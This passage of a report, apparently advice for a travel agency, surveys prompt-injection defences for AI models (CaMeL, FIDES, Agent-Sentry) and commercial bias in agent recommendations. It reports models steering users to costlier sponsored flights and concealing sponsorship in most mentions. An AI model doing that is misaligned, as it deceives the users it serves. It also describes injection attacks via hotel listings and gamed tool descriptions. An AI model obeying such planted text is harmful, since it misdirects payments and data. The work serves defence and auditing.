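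CaMeL's protection makes assistants considerably less useful. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that it completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo. Sequeira and Iqbal found that it blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of tasks on a mix of AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with open-ended tasks. The different tasks could account for much of the gap between the two completion rates. AgentDyn's developers report that CaMeL completed none of their open-ended tasks, and averaging 67% on AgentDojo's four settings with zero on AgentDyn's three would give 38%. CaMeL fixes its plan before it sees any results, so it does badly when the next step depends on earlier results.

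It is also slow, taking 26.6 seconds per task in the same test, while the other systems took 4 to 5 seconds. And somebody has to write a policy for each tool and keep it current. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security start-up, expect this to become unmanageable in companies with hundreds of tools.

### FIDES

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary way of working, in which the model looks at each result before choosing its next step. It hides only the parts that would make the conversation untrusted:

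1. The software labels each field of a tool result separately.
2. If a field's label is stricter than the conversation's, the software stores the field and shows the model a variable name in its place. The model might see the booking company's reference number for Hotel A, but only a placeholder for the description.
3. The model can pass the placeholder to another tool without seeing what it stands for.
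4. If the model needs something from inside, it can put a question to a quarantined model, whose answer goes into a new placeholder.
5. The model can also open a placeholder. The conversation then takes on the stricter label, and the rules may close some tools for the rest of the task.
6. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against that tool's rule.

Very short answers are an exception. A deployer can let a yes or no guide an action even when it comes from untrusted text, because a single bit is too little to hold an instruction.

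Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without the final check, 21 injections succeeded, about as many as with the tool filter. With the check, none did. An ordinary assistant with the same check also stopped every attack, but it completed fewer tasks in three of the four settings. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Setting | Ordinary assistant, no checks | Ordinary assistant with checks | FIDES with checks |
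|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The travel row should interest the agency because FIDES did much worse there than the simpler design. Many of the travel tools were allowed to run in an untrusted conversation as long as no private data leaked, so hiding text had no benefit, and GPT-4o often mishandled the placeholders. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Much of the shortfall therefore came from the model and should shrink with newer ones.

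The result of zero successful attacks needs careful interpretation. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would come from, while an agency has to guess. They also reviewed the successes that AgentDojo had counted and removed some, including attacks that altered only the text of an answer. They showed that the check stops every attack that breaks the rules, provided the labels are right.

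### The cost in approvals

Completion rates make these systems look worse than they are, because many assistants already ask the user before every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted the approvals an assistant needed across all the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary assistant that asked before every such action needed 48.2 approvals on average. Adding label checks, so that it asked only when an action broke a rule, reduced this to 32.4 with no loss in completed tasks, and FIDES needed 18.8.

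Their own system, PRUDENTIA, improves on FIDES by telling the model what the labels and rules are, so that it can plan around them. Without any approvals, it completed 59.1% of the tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary assistant. With another model, o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

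PRUDENTIA did best on WASP, a test of browsing agents on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. No attack succeeded, and PRUDENTIA needed no approvals. In nearly every configuration, it also completed more tasks than an ordinary assistant, which was often confused by planted text. But the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the assistant never had to read what other users had written, as it would when comparing hotels.

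### Agent-Sentry

CaMeL and FIDES depend on people to write labels and rules. Sequeira and Iqbal designed Agent-Sentry to learn from records of earlier runs instead. For every run it builds a provenance graph, which shows where each value in each tool call came from: the user's request, a trusted tool or an untrusted one. When the assistant proposes an action, up to three checks follow:

1. A classifier compares the graph with those of earlier runs and allows the action, blocks it or leaves it undecided. It looks at where values came from and in what order the assistant called its tools, and doesn't interpret the text.
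2. If the case is undecided, the software looks up sensitive values, such as account numbers, in a list from earlier legitimate runs. It allows the action if the values are known and come from trusted sources.
3. A language model judges whatever remains by comparing the action with the user's request.

A payment to the agency's usual account would probably pass the first or second check. A payment to a new account number from Hotel A's listing would probably reach the judge, unless the classifier blocked it first. The judge would then have to decide whether the traveller had asked for that payment.

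On a benchmark that Sequeira and Iqbal built themselves, with 5,380 recorded runs, Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of the legitimate runs and blocked 96.8% of the attacks. Only 3.1% of decisions reached the judge, so the checks added less than a tenth of a second per run. They also compared it with CaMeL and with Progent, which limits tool calls through hand-written rules, on AgentDojo and AgentDyn:

| System | Legitimate tasks allowed or completed | Attacks blocked | Seconds per task |
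|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, simple rules in the first check | 87.1% | 93.2% | 5.46 |
| Agent-Sentry, trained classifier | 69.1% | 91.2% | 4.30 |
| Progent | 93.7% | 88.4% | 4.26 |
| CaMeL | 31.0% | 99.3% | 26.60 |

The paper's abstract gives better figures, 95.1% and 94.3%, but these come from a version fitted and tested on the same runs. Sequeira and Iqbal defend this by saying that the policies for Progent and CaMeL also covered the whole benchmark. The figures in the table come from runs held back for testing, so they are a better guide to how Agent-Sentry would treat a request it hasn't seen. They show that it blocks more attacks than Progent but also more legitimate work. The comparison with CaMeL is also slightly uneven, because Agent-Sentry reviewed recordings, while CaMeL had to carry out the tasks itself.

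How much a deployer gains depends on its records. When Sequeira and Iqbal fitted the trained classifier on their own benchmark and then applied it to AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it allowed only 64.4% of legitimate runs. A new travel agency with a few dozen past bookings is likely to have similar trouble.

Unlike CaMeL and FIDES, Agent-Sentry relies on the assistant's own model to label where each value came from, and an attacker may already have manipulated that model. The software checks some of these labels against the original text, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The tests also replayed recorded attacks, none of which were written to defeat Agent-Sentry. CAISI's tests showed that attacks written for a particular target can succeed far more often than older ones, so Agent-Sentry's block rates are probably optimistic.

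### Intent-to-execution integrity

These systems protect different things, and a deployer can't easily tell what a particular combination leaves open. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, propose a standard to measure them against. They compare an agent to a compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions and must preserve its meaning along the way. An agent should likewise turn a request into actions without letting anyone else change what the user meant. They break this down into four properties:

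| Property | What it requires | How the hotel example could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action traces back to an instruction from the user | The listing makes the assistant send an email |
| Data flow integrity | Values reach only the places their source permits | The traveller's passport number ends up in a message to a hotel |
| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant or manipulative text does not change a decision | Boastful wording makes the assistant prefer Hotel A |
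| Tool integrity | Each tool does what it declares and nothing else | The booking tool also copies the traveller's files |

This is a position paper, so it does not report tasks completed, attacks stopped or running costs. Its main result is an assessment of 11 existing defences, none of which covers all four properties. Qu and colleagues judge that CaMeL fully protects instructions and data flow but does not protect judgment or tools. CaMeL and FIDES both assume that tools are honest, so neither would help against a booking company that cheats.

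Judgment is the hardest property to protect. Qu and colleagues write it as *J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*), where *J* is the assistant's decision, *q* the user's request, *d* the outside data and δ added text that does not change the right answer. The assistant should make the same decision with or without the added text. A label can't enforce this, because the assistant has to read the listing to judge the hotel, and the label is the same whether the description is sober or manipulative.

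### Why the false refund term still reaches the traveller

Suppose again that neither room is refundable, but the booking tool marks Hotel A as refundable. In CaMeL, the quarantined model correctly extracts "yes", and the interpreter tags it as untrusted. The assistant then tells the traveller that Hotel A is refundable, and no rule stops it because the rules apply to tool calls. Costa and colleagues explicitly treat a reply to the user as inconsequential, and Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL does not inspect the final output.

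The traveller agrees to the price, and the agency pays €420 to the right account. Every value in the payment has an acceptable source and every check passes, but controls on actions do not establish that content is true. The traveller later cancels and loses the money.

Neither label shows whether content is true. "Untrusted" means that an outsider could have written the content, and nearly every correct price the agency shows has that label. If the agency decided to trust the booking company's refund field, the false "yes" would still be false, and it could now trigger actions as well. FIDES's exception for short answers has the same effect, because one bit is too little to carry an instruction but enough to misstate a refund term.

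Planted instructions can also get through this way if they affect only the answer. A quarantined model has no tools, but a listing can still influence what it writes. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the model return an empty summary. Hotel A could likewise get itself recommended without causing a forbidden call. Neither Costa and colleagues nor Sequeira and Iqbal count such attacks among those their systems should stop.

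Microsoft's guide suggests doing without FIDES when the worst case is "a wrong answer, not a wrong action". That makes sense for an assistant that summarises articles, but travellers may act on a wrong answer from a travel agency's assistant. If the assistant repeats the account number from the listing, the traveller can still make the blocked payment from their own bank. The agency can reduce this risk by treating the reply as an action with its own rule, which Costa and colleagues' design allows. For example, the rule could keep any account number from an untrusted source out of the answer.

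It can't use such a rule for refund terms, since they all come from the listings. The labels still show which statements come only from the hotel, so the agency knows which ones to confirm with a second source before it takes payment.

### Strict rules or loose ones

Microsoft's toolkit includes FIDES as an experimental feature. A deployer can set the software to block an action that breaks a rule, ask the user, or only record what it would have blocked. The agency should begin by only recording, using ordinary bookings. If the rules would have blocked one booking in three, the agency should revise them before enforcing them.

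A system can ask the user instead of allowing or blocking an action outright, but this safeguard weakens with repeated use. Willison warns that people who get constant requests for approval start saying yes to everything. Microsoft's approval prompt names the tool and the label that caused the block, which the company admits is still coarse. A traveller who reads that a payment tool has met an "untrusted context" learns very little. Reading "this account number comes from the hotel's own description" would give them a reason to stop.

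Tallam and Miller suggest stricter checks for actions that could do more harm. Reading public information would need only a basic check, and changes within the user's own account would need a quick confirmation. Irreversible steps such as payments would need the full set of checks plus strong approval. They don't test this on CaMeL, but it suits the agency well because its assistant mostly does searches.

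Lists of approved recipients are simpler still, but they don't account for why an action is taken. Sequeira and Iqbal describe a colleague's address that is a legitimate recipient in some tasks and the attacker's target in others. A list must either include the address and let the attack through, or omit it and block the legitimate tasks. On their benchmark, Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of legitimate runs.

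A deployer with a narrow purpose can avoid much of this dilemma. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Willison covers a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that recommends designs that deliberately keep agents from solving arbitrary tasks. A travel assistant doesn't need to handle arbitrary tasks, so the agency gives up little by following this advice.

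### Whole results or single values

The agency can label a whole search result or each value in it. GitHub's MCP server labels whole results. According to Microsoft, which worked with GitHub on this feature, the server marks everything from a public repository as public and untrusted, and everything from a private one as private and trusted. An experimental feature in GitHub's command-line assistant then keeps one label for the entire conversation. This approach is easy but imprecise. A single untrusted description would cause the booking company's reference number in the same result to be labeled untrusted too, along with everything the assistant does afterwards.

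Labelling individual values blocks less work, as FIDES shows, but takes more effort. With Microsoft's gateway for adding labels to existing MCP servers, a deployer has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that passes the labels on, and write or choose a policy. Somebody must also know who can write to each field. The booking company generates the reference number, for example, but hotel staff may type in the refund terms, and the field names don't show who wrote the contents.

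As a shortcut, Microsoft suggests inferring labels and rules from the marks that MCP tools already have, such as read-only or destructive. A tool marked as read-only and closed to outside parties could then always run. But nothing in MCP checks these marks, and many tools lack them. The agency should also set the labels itself where it can, because a dishonest provider could mark its own results as trusted.

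Hiding some values can also lead a model to guess. In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tasks, the user asked the assistant to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The software hid the transactions' subject lines, because outsiders write them, but showed the amounts. The model judged one large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. No rule blocked the change, because the model had used only trusted values.

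A mixed approach seems best for the agency. It can label whole results from tools that only feed the search, and label individual values that end up in a payment or a message.

### When the user tells the assistant to follow an outside text

All these systems assume that instructions come from the user and data from elsewhere, but people don't always keep the two apart. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the assistant to follow instructions in a file, such as paying a bill. FIDES blocks most of these tasks, and Costa and colleagues consider this the intended behavior because the software cannot distinguish a real bill from a planted one. Sequeira and Iqbal object that real users would usually state at least one important detail themselves, such as the account to pay. If so, the benchmark overstates how often strict rules block legitimate requests.

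Qu and colleagues accept such requests. When a user says "follow this recipe", the recipe's steps count as authorised "within the delegated scope". The principle is sensible, but somebody still has to determine the scope. If a traveller says to do whatever the hotel needs to confirm the booking, that surely covers sending an arrival time and may cover paying a deposit, but it surely doesn't cover sending the hotel the traveller's other bookings.

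Kolluri and colleagues let the user endorse a text as trusted. If a to-do list in an email has ten items, the assistant can ask once whether to trust the email and then carry out all ten, instead of asking for ten approvals. But the endorsement covers the whole text, including any line the user skimmed over. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to later work. They decided against a similar blanket permission for releasing private data because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

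Agent-Sentry leaves such cases to its judge, which looks for commands and claims of authority in places where they don't belong. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that this won't reliably catch a fake invoice that differs from a real one only in its account number. An endorsement wouldn't catch it either, unless the user knew the right account.

The agency could let travellers endorse a hotel's instructions if the text is short and the screen shows all of it. It should still ask them separately before making any payment or releasing personal data, and show the recipient, the amount and where each came from. If the recipient's account differs from the one on file, a member of staff should call the hotel on a number that didn't come from the listing.

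## Finding and disclosing commercial bias in results

A hotel can pay for first place in a list to try to win the assistant's recommendation, without planting an instruction or lying about its refund terms. Provenance labels won't reveal the payment, because they record who could have written a text, and are the same whether or not the hotel paid for its place.

Money can enter the hotel answer at five points:

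| Where money enters | In the hotel example | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of tool | Of two connected booking companies, the assistant calls the one that spent more on its description | The agency, from its log of calls |
| The tool's ranking | The booking company lists Hotel A first because A pays a higher commission | The booking company |
| Paid items in the results | The booking company adds a hotel that paid to appear | The agency, if the item has a label |
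| Content written for assistants | Hotel A hires a firm to rewrite its listing so that assistants prefer it | Anyone who kept the old listing |
| The assistant's own side | The agency or the assistant's maker earns more when the traveller books A | Whoever earns the money |

### Which tool the assistant calls

If the agency connects two booking companies, the assistant chooses between them largely by the description each company wrote of its own tool. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that when tools competed, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used those with suitably edited descriptions more than 10 times as often as those with the original descriptions. *BiasBusters* (2025) compared tools that do the same job and found some bias in every model it tested. Some models strongly favoured one provider, and others favoured tools that came earlier in the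 list.

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested separate influences on which tool a model chooses. In each trial, a model received one request and two tool listings that differed in a single respect, and had to call exactly one tool. Every trial ran with the listings in both orders. Descriptions that combined four kinds of uncheckable praise raised a tool's share of the calls by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4 nano and 43 for GPT-5.4 mini. When the two listings were identical, both models chose the first one more often, by 72 points. A checkable specification helped a tool about as much as a single superlative did.

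Praise sometimes led a model to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. When the task depended on a number, such as the size of a file or of a group, nano chose a tool whose limit was too low 16% of the time without praise and 51% of the time with it. Praise never led either model to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. By analogy, praise is unlikely to win a booking company searches for a city it doesn't serve, but it might win the company a request for forty guests when it can book only five.

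Both are small models. In a looser, exploratory test on five models, all five preferred sales copy to a neutral description, but the effect of order varied, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second tool in the list. Telling the models that some tools were commercial partners changed only Claude's choices. Changing the listings worked better. Nano picked the capable tool 49% of the time when the weaker tool was praised and the limits were buried in prose, and 88% of the time when the limits were in separate fields and there was no sales text.

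The agency's own software passes the tool list to the model, so the agency can replace both companies' descriptions with neutral ones and shuffle their order. With only two booking companies, having the assistant call both every time is even simpler.

### How the tool ranks its results

If the booking company sells Hotel A first place in its search results, the hotel's gain depends on how strongly the order of the results affects the assistant's choice. Estimates of that effect vary widely.

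Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They generated 500 scenarios for each of eight kinds of product, and randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. Then they fitted a standard choice model, in which the chance that the assistant buys product *j* is

P(*j*) = exp(*U*_*j*) / Σ_*k* exp(*U*_*k*)

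Here *U* adds up the effects of position, labels, rating, number of reviews and the logarithm of price, and the sum runs over all eight products. Because price enters as a logarithm, the price increase that cancels the benefit of the top row is exp(β_row / |β_price|) − 1. For GPT-4.1, the two coefficients were 1.045 and −1.612, which gives about 91%. A product could therefore cost almost twice as much in the top row as in the bottom row and sell equally well. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the equivalent price increase was only 17%.

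These effects persisted when the assistants received only a plain ranked list, which is much closer than a web page to what a booking tool returns. Telling the assistants to ignore position did not help much.

In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) found a much smaller effect for hotels. They asked twelve models to recommend one of five invented hotels with randomly assigned features. A top guest rating raised a hotel's chance by 31.6 points and a high price lowered it by 30.0, while being listed first was worth about $12 a night. That is less than the €15 a night difference between Hotels A and B, so an average model that sees both would probably still choose B. But the models varied widely, and one model's preference for the first hotel was about ten times as strong as the average.

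Some models choose almost entirely by list order. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices among real New York hotels and repeated every choice with the order swapped. Five small models chose the first hotel between 88% and 100% of the time, regardless of what it offered. A booking company that sets the order can therefore determine nearly all of the bookings such a model makes.

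More reasoning seems to make a model's choices depend less on how listings are ranked. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with records of human shoppers. A low rank reduced the attention a listing got from models less than it did for people, and position affected the final choice mostly when the models reasoned little. An agency that picks a small model with little reasoning to save money is therefore more exposed to paid ranking.

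How quickly a business replies can affect an assistant's choice more than its rank in the search results. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft's simulated market, assistants ask businesses for offers and then choose. Position in the search results had modest effects, but every model strongly favoured the first offer to arrive. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it every time in some conditions. Even in the scenario where GPT-4.1 spread its choices most, it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. If the agency's assistant asks several booking companies for quotes, its software should wait until all the replies have arrived or a deadline has passed before showing any to the model.

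The agency can also shuffle a tool's list or sort it by price before the model reads it, but neither step restores a hotel that the booking company left out.

### Paid items inside the results

In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for advertising on public MCP servers in November 2026. They contacted 332,130 server addresses, of which 101,363 answered and listed what they offer. They called tools that only read data, searched the replies for sponsored labels, commission links and traces of known ad networks, and used language models to check the candidates. They found evidence of advertising on 579 servers, or 0.57% of those that answered, and 226 of these returned ads during the test.

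The count is a lower bound, partly because 159,724 addresses required a login. It also depends on visible traces of advertising, so a booking company that ranks hotels by commission but returns ordinary links would be classified as free of advertising.

On about half of the 226 servers, the operator had inserted the ads itself, mostly as affiliate links, which earn it a commission when somebody buys. An affiliate link doesn't prove the result is slanted, since the operator may earn commission on something it would have listed anyway. Sponsored items are more worrying because they can change what appears and in what order, but the researchers found operators adding them on only 9 servers.

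The ads also depended on the wording of the query. When the researchers repeated a query, the two sets of ads had an overlap of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they kept the topic but changed the intent, mostly by adding a wish to buy, the overlap fell by 0.40. The same tool may therefore show different paid links to a traveller who asks about a city and one who wants to book there tonight.

An assistant that can see a sponsorship label tends to favor the product less. In the experiment by Allouah and colleagues, a "Sponsored" tag cut a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. In Wang's exploratory test, a heavily promoted tool lost 26 to 34 points in four of five models when it carried the label. The effect may be weaker in an agency's own assistant. Pouryousef and colleagues cite an experiment in which it shrank when the model was instructed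 that it worked for a booking platform.

An ad usually also buys a better position, which can more than offset the effect of the label. Based on the coefficients that Allouah and colleagues report, moving to the top row multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by Claude Sonnet 4 by about 3.4, while the label multiplied them by 0.87, so the two together about tripled the odds. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two factors were 1.41 and 0.77, so a labelled ad in the top row gained almost nothing.

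### Listings written for assistants

Hotel A can also pay to have its own description rewritten. In another test, Allouah and colleagues had a model act as a seller's consultant. They gave the model a product's features and its competitors' sales, and told it to rewrite the description to appeal to the assistant that was buying, without inventing features. In three quarters of the cases, a single rewrite made no significant difference. In the rest, the gains were large, up to 23.6 percentage points of market share for one phone cover. The average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 points, depending on which model did the buying.

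Firms already sell this service to hotels under the name generative engine optimisation, but their advice may not help much yet. The industry tells hotels to reply to guest reviews, but Baig and colleagues found that visible replies had no effect on the models' recommendations. An environmental certificate raised a hotel's chance of being recommended by 11.6 percentage points, making it the third strongest factor after rating and price.

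Earning a certificate changes something about a hotel that a guest may care about, but rewording its description does not. Under Qu and colleagues' judgment integrity standard, a decision must not change when the right answer hasn't, so rewording alone should not affect which hotel the assistant picks. Qu and colleagues find that filters for planted instructions protect judgment only partly, and an appealing description contains no instruction for them to detect. The agency can reduce the effect of wording by giving the model the price, rating and refund terms as separate fields and leaving out the hotel's own prose, though this also removes details that some travellers want, such as how quiet the rooms are.

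### When the agency or the assistant's maker earns the money

So far the assistant has been neutral and others have tried to influence it, but the agency itself could also ask it to favour certain hotels. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with flights in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. The operator's standing instructions suggested, but did not require, that the model prioritise sponsoring airlines. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one at little more than half the price. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial so that a model's bias towards a particular airline would not distort the result.

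Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. The average rate was 64.1% for users whose messages suggested a well-paid job and 48.6% for users who seemed poorer. The size of the commission had a less consistent effect than the cost to the user, so many models seem to favour sponsors by default, regardless of how much the operator would earn.

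In a second experiment, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. Many models brought up a sponsored flight anyway. The researchers found no false statements about cost, duration or stopovers, but models that mentioned the sponsored flight left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. The models that resisted sponsors best were no better at disclosing sponsorship. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, but it concealed the sponsorship nearly every time it mentioned a sponsored flight.

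*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated these experiments on twelve models and found that a short request from the user for a comparison table removed the preference for sponsored products in every model, except for products that would harm the user, such as predatory loans. Most travellers won't know to ask for a table, though, and a table can't include a hotel that the booking tool never returned.

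Telling a model to serve only the customer isn't always enough to prevent commercial bias. When Wu and colleagues gave models this instruction, many improved, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A travel agency would do better to keep commission rates out of the model's instructions.

The largest assistants now carry their own advertising. Pouryousef and colleagues list OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies with advertising products for chat apps and agents. OpenAI has begun showing ads in ChatGPT, and Pouryousef and colleagues cite an audit that found them below the answer and separate from its text. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of how assistants earn money, reports that OpenAI and Microsoft both say sponsored content should stay distinct from ordinary answers and should not influence them.

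Anthropic's published commitments mostly concern its directory. It bans advertising there, including sponsored content and "paid product placements", unless it agrees to an exception in writing. Listing is free, and Anthropic rules out preferred connectors and "recommending one connector over another", though it has strategic partnerships with some companies. Claude also suggests connectors during a chat when they seem relevant to the task, and according to Anthropic, every connector in the directory is eligible. Anthropic's description of this feature gives no rule for choosing between two equally relevant booking companies. The directory also ranks connectors by usage, so one that becomes popular early can stay ahead without paying anyone.

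None of these commitments covers how a booking company ranks its hotels. Placing ads below the answer keeps ads sold by the assistant's maker out of the answer itself, but a hotel list sorted by commission arrives as an ordinary tool result. Anthropic's ban doesn't mention commission.

### Disclosure duties, and where a label gets lost

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to disclose advertising clearly and conspicuously. Wu and colleagues point out that an advertiser can also violate Section 5 of the FTC Act with a ranking that looks objective but secretly depends on payment. A hotel list sorted by commission comes close to fitting that description.

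In the European Union, Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label ads and tell users on whose behalf each ad appears and why they are seeing it. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires traders who show consumers search results to clearly disclose any payment for a higher rank. The 2019 amendment that added this rule treats an increased commission as payment if it leads specifically to a higher rank. US Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill that would ban chatbot advertising to minors, and has questioned seven AI companies about their safeguards.

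All these rules assume a person looking at a screen with the label next to the ad, whereas the traveller sees only what the model writes. It is unclear whether a single recommended hotel counts as a search result, or whether the agency's assistant counts as a platform. Even if every company in the chain means to comply, a label can disappear at several points on the way:

1. The booking company may never attach one. Of the 6,499 ads that Pouryousef and colleagues examined, 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, 30.0% named the advertiser and 5.5% gave a reason for the selection. Another 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure that the researchers looked for.
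2. The disclosure may sit in the tool's general description instead of beside the item. The model then learns that some hotels have paid, but not which ones.
3. The agency's software may strip the label out. In a design like CaMeL, a plan that asks only for price and refund terms will lose the word "sponsored".
4. The model may leave the label out of its answer. No published study has measured how often this happens to labels in tool results. The 65% that Wu and colleagues found is a warning, but in their test the model learned of the sponsorship from the operator's instructions.
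5. The traveller may overlook it. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early experiment with ads written into chatbot answers, found that people often failed to recognise them, even with a disclosure. The ads lowered the model's scores on some standard tests by only about 2%, so a drop in quality wouldn't give them away either.

Pouryousef and colleagues propose adding a standard annotation to every paid item in an MCP result. It would label the item as sponsored and give the advertiser, the reason the tool selected the item, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The application could then display these facts next to the item whatever the model writes. Including the destination matters because 64.9% of the ad links hid it, mostly behind a redirect on the operator's own site. Ordinary ad-blocking lists don't help much, since the best-known one matched only 4.5% of the links.

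Without waiting for a standard, the agency can require the booking company to send a paid-placement field with each hotel, and have its own software print a notice beside any hotel marked as paid. This still relies on the booking company's honesty, although the agency can check the links for commission codes. A false "not sponsored" would be worse than no field, because neither the assistant nor the traveller would treat the listing with the caution they usually apply to ads.

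### How to test for bias

An assistant may recommend an expensive option even when no one has paid for the recommendation. Kireyev found that, given identical choices between two hotels and no sponsor, GPT-5.4 booked rooms averaging $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini booked rooms averaging $393. Models differ in how much weight they give quality. Asking the assistant to explain its choice doesn't settle whether someone paid for it, either. Baig and colleagues found that list position affected models' choices, though the models never gave it as a reason, and that models cited hotel brands far more than brands affected their choices.

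An auditor therefore has to change one thing at a time and see whether the choice changes. The published studies suggest these swaps:

1. Reverse the order of the hotels and leave everything else alone.
2. Add a sponsored label to a hotel, then remove it.
3. Exchange the names of two hotels while keeping their prices and ratings in place. Of the 23 models in Kireyev's study that responded to the options, 11 preferred all five big chains to otherwise equal independent hotels, or 7 once the analysis allowed for neighbourhood. Without this swap, an auditor could mistake a model's fondness for a chain for the effect of a payment.
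4. Reword a description without changing any facts.
5. Change what the traveller reveals about their income.

The order test is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the agency takes 200 past searches with two suitable hotels each and runs each search twice, once with the hotels in each order. An assistant that ignores order picks the same hotel both times, so it picks the first-listed hotel in exactly 200 of the 400 runs. If it picks the first-listed hotel in 260 runs, then order decided the choice in at least 60 of the 200 searches. As in the tests for planted instructions, the agency should repeat each search several times before it trusts a small difference.

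The agency should extend the label test to the final answer, count how often the traveller learns that a recommended hotel paid, and repeat the audit whenever the model changes. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to the top one, although the shop hadn't changed.

All five swaps test the assistant, which can pass them all even if the booking company sells the top spot in its results. To test the company, the agency can send the same search repeatedly in fresh sessions, as Pouryousef and colleagues did, and then vary only the signs that the traveller is ready to buy. This shows whether the company adjusts its list to the customer, but the agency needs the commission rates to investigate whether hotels pay for their places. If hotels that pay higher commissions rank higher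 than their price, rating and location would predict, the agency has grounds to ask why, but not yet proof, because guests may also book those hotels more often. Searching a second booking company for the same dates would at least reveal cheaper hotels that the first one left out.

### The case for paid placement

Commission helps pay for hotel data, so the booking company can offer its tool to the agency at little or no charge. Advertising similarly helps pay for an assistant that people use without a subscription. *Monetizing Intelligence* mathematically models a company that sells subscriptions and shows ads. In the model, ad revenue helps pay for quality, so a company that faces a cap on ads redesigns its plans and has less reason to offer a good service to the users those ads support. A strict cap can therefore hurt some of the people it is meant to protect, although fewer ads would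 make users better off if quality were fixed. The harm from a cap is a theoretical result and depends on how much of the ad revenue the company spends on quality.

The usual reply is that an assistant, unlike a newspaper or a search page, acts for its user. Sally Hubbard argues in Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* that policymakers must either make AI agents work for their users or make sure users know when an agent works for a company. An issue brief from Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI research and policy institute, describes an AI travel agent that checks prices against what it has learned about the user's preferences and willingness to pay. If that agent also earned a commission, it could steer each traveller to the most expensive room they would accept.

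The argument from funding supports advertising that travellers can recognise, but it doesn't show that the payment has to influence the recommendation. Voluntary labelling probably won't be enough. Assistants tend to avoid items marked as sponsored, so a tool provider that labels its ads honestly can lose sales to one that doesn't. Honest providers therefore have a reason to want a common rule.

The agency's incentive to favour expensive hotels depends largely on how it earns its share. If it takes the same 15% of every booking, it earns €63.00 from Hotel A and €56.25 from Hotel B. It therefore gains €6.75 when the assistant recommends Hotel A, which costs the traveller €45 more. A fixed fee per booking would remove this incentive, because the agency would earn the same amount from either hotel.

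## Showing users which source an answer rests on

The traveller reads that Hotel A costs €140 a night and is refundable. To judge this claim, they need to know whether the assistant called a tool, what the tool returned, which parts of the answer come from that result, and who runs the tool. Most assistants offer a citation instead, usually a small number or a link. A citation works better for a web page than for a booking database, which may have no public page for the traveller to open.

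A citation can fail in three ways. If an assistant cites a page for Hotel A's refund terms, the link may lead nowhere, the page may describe the hotel without mentioning refunds, or the terms it clearly states may be out of date. A test of citations has to specify whether it checks that the source exists, supports the claim, or is reliable. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) separates the first two. Under its grading scheme, a claim passes the first check if the cited document exists and is on topic, even if the claim distorts it. Later checks look for the distortion. A company that ran only the first check could truthfully advertise that its assistant cites a source for every claim, even if some of those claims distorted their sources.

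### Sources in news answers

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rate 2,709 answers to 30 questions from real audiences. The free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity generated the answers in May and June 2025. The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and significant accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each.

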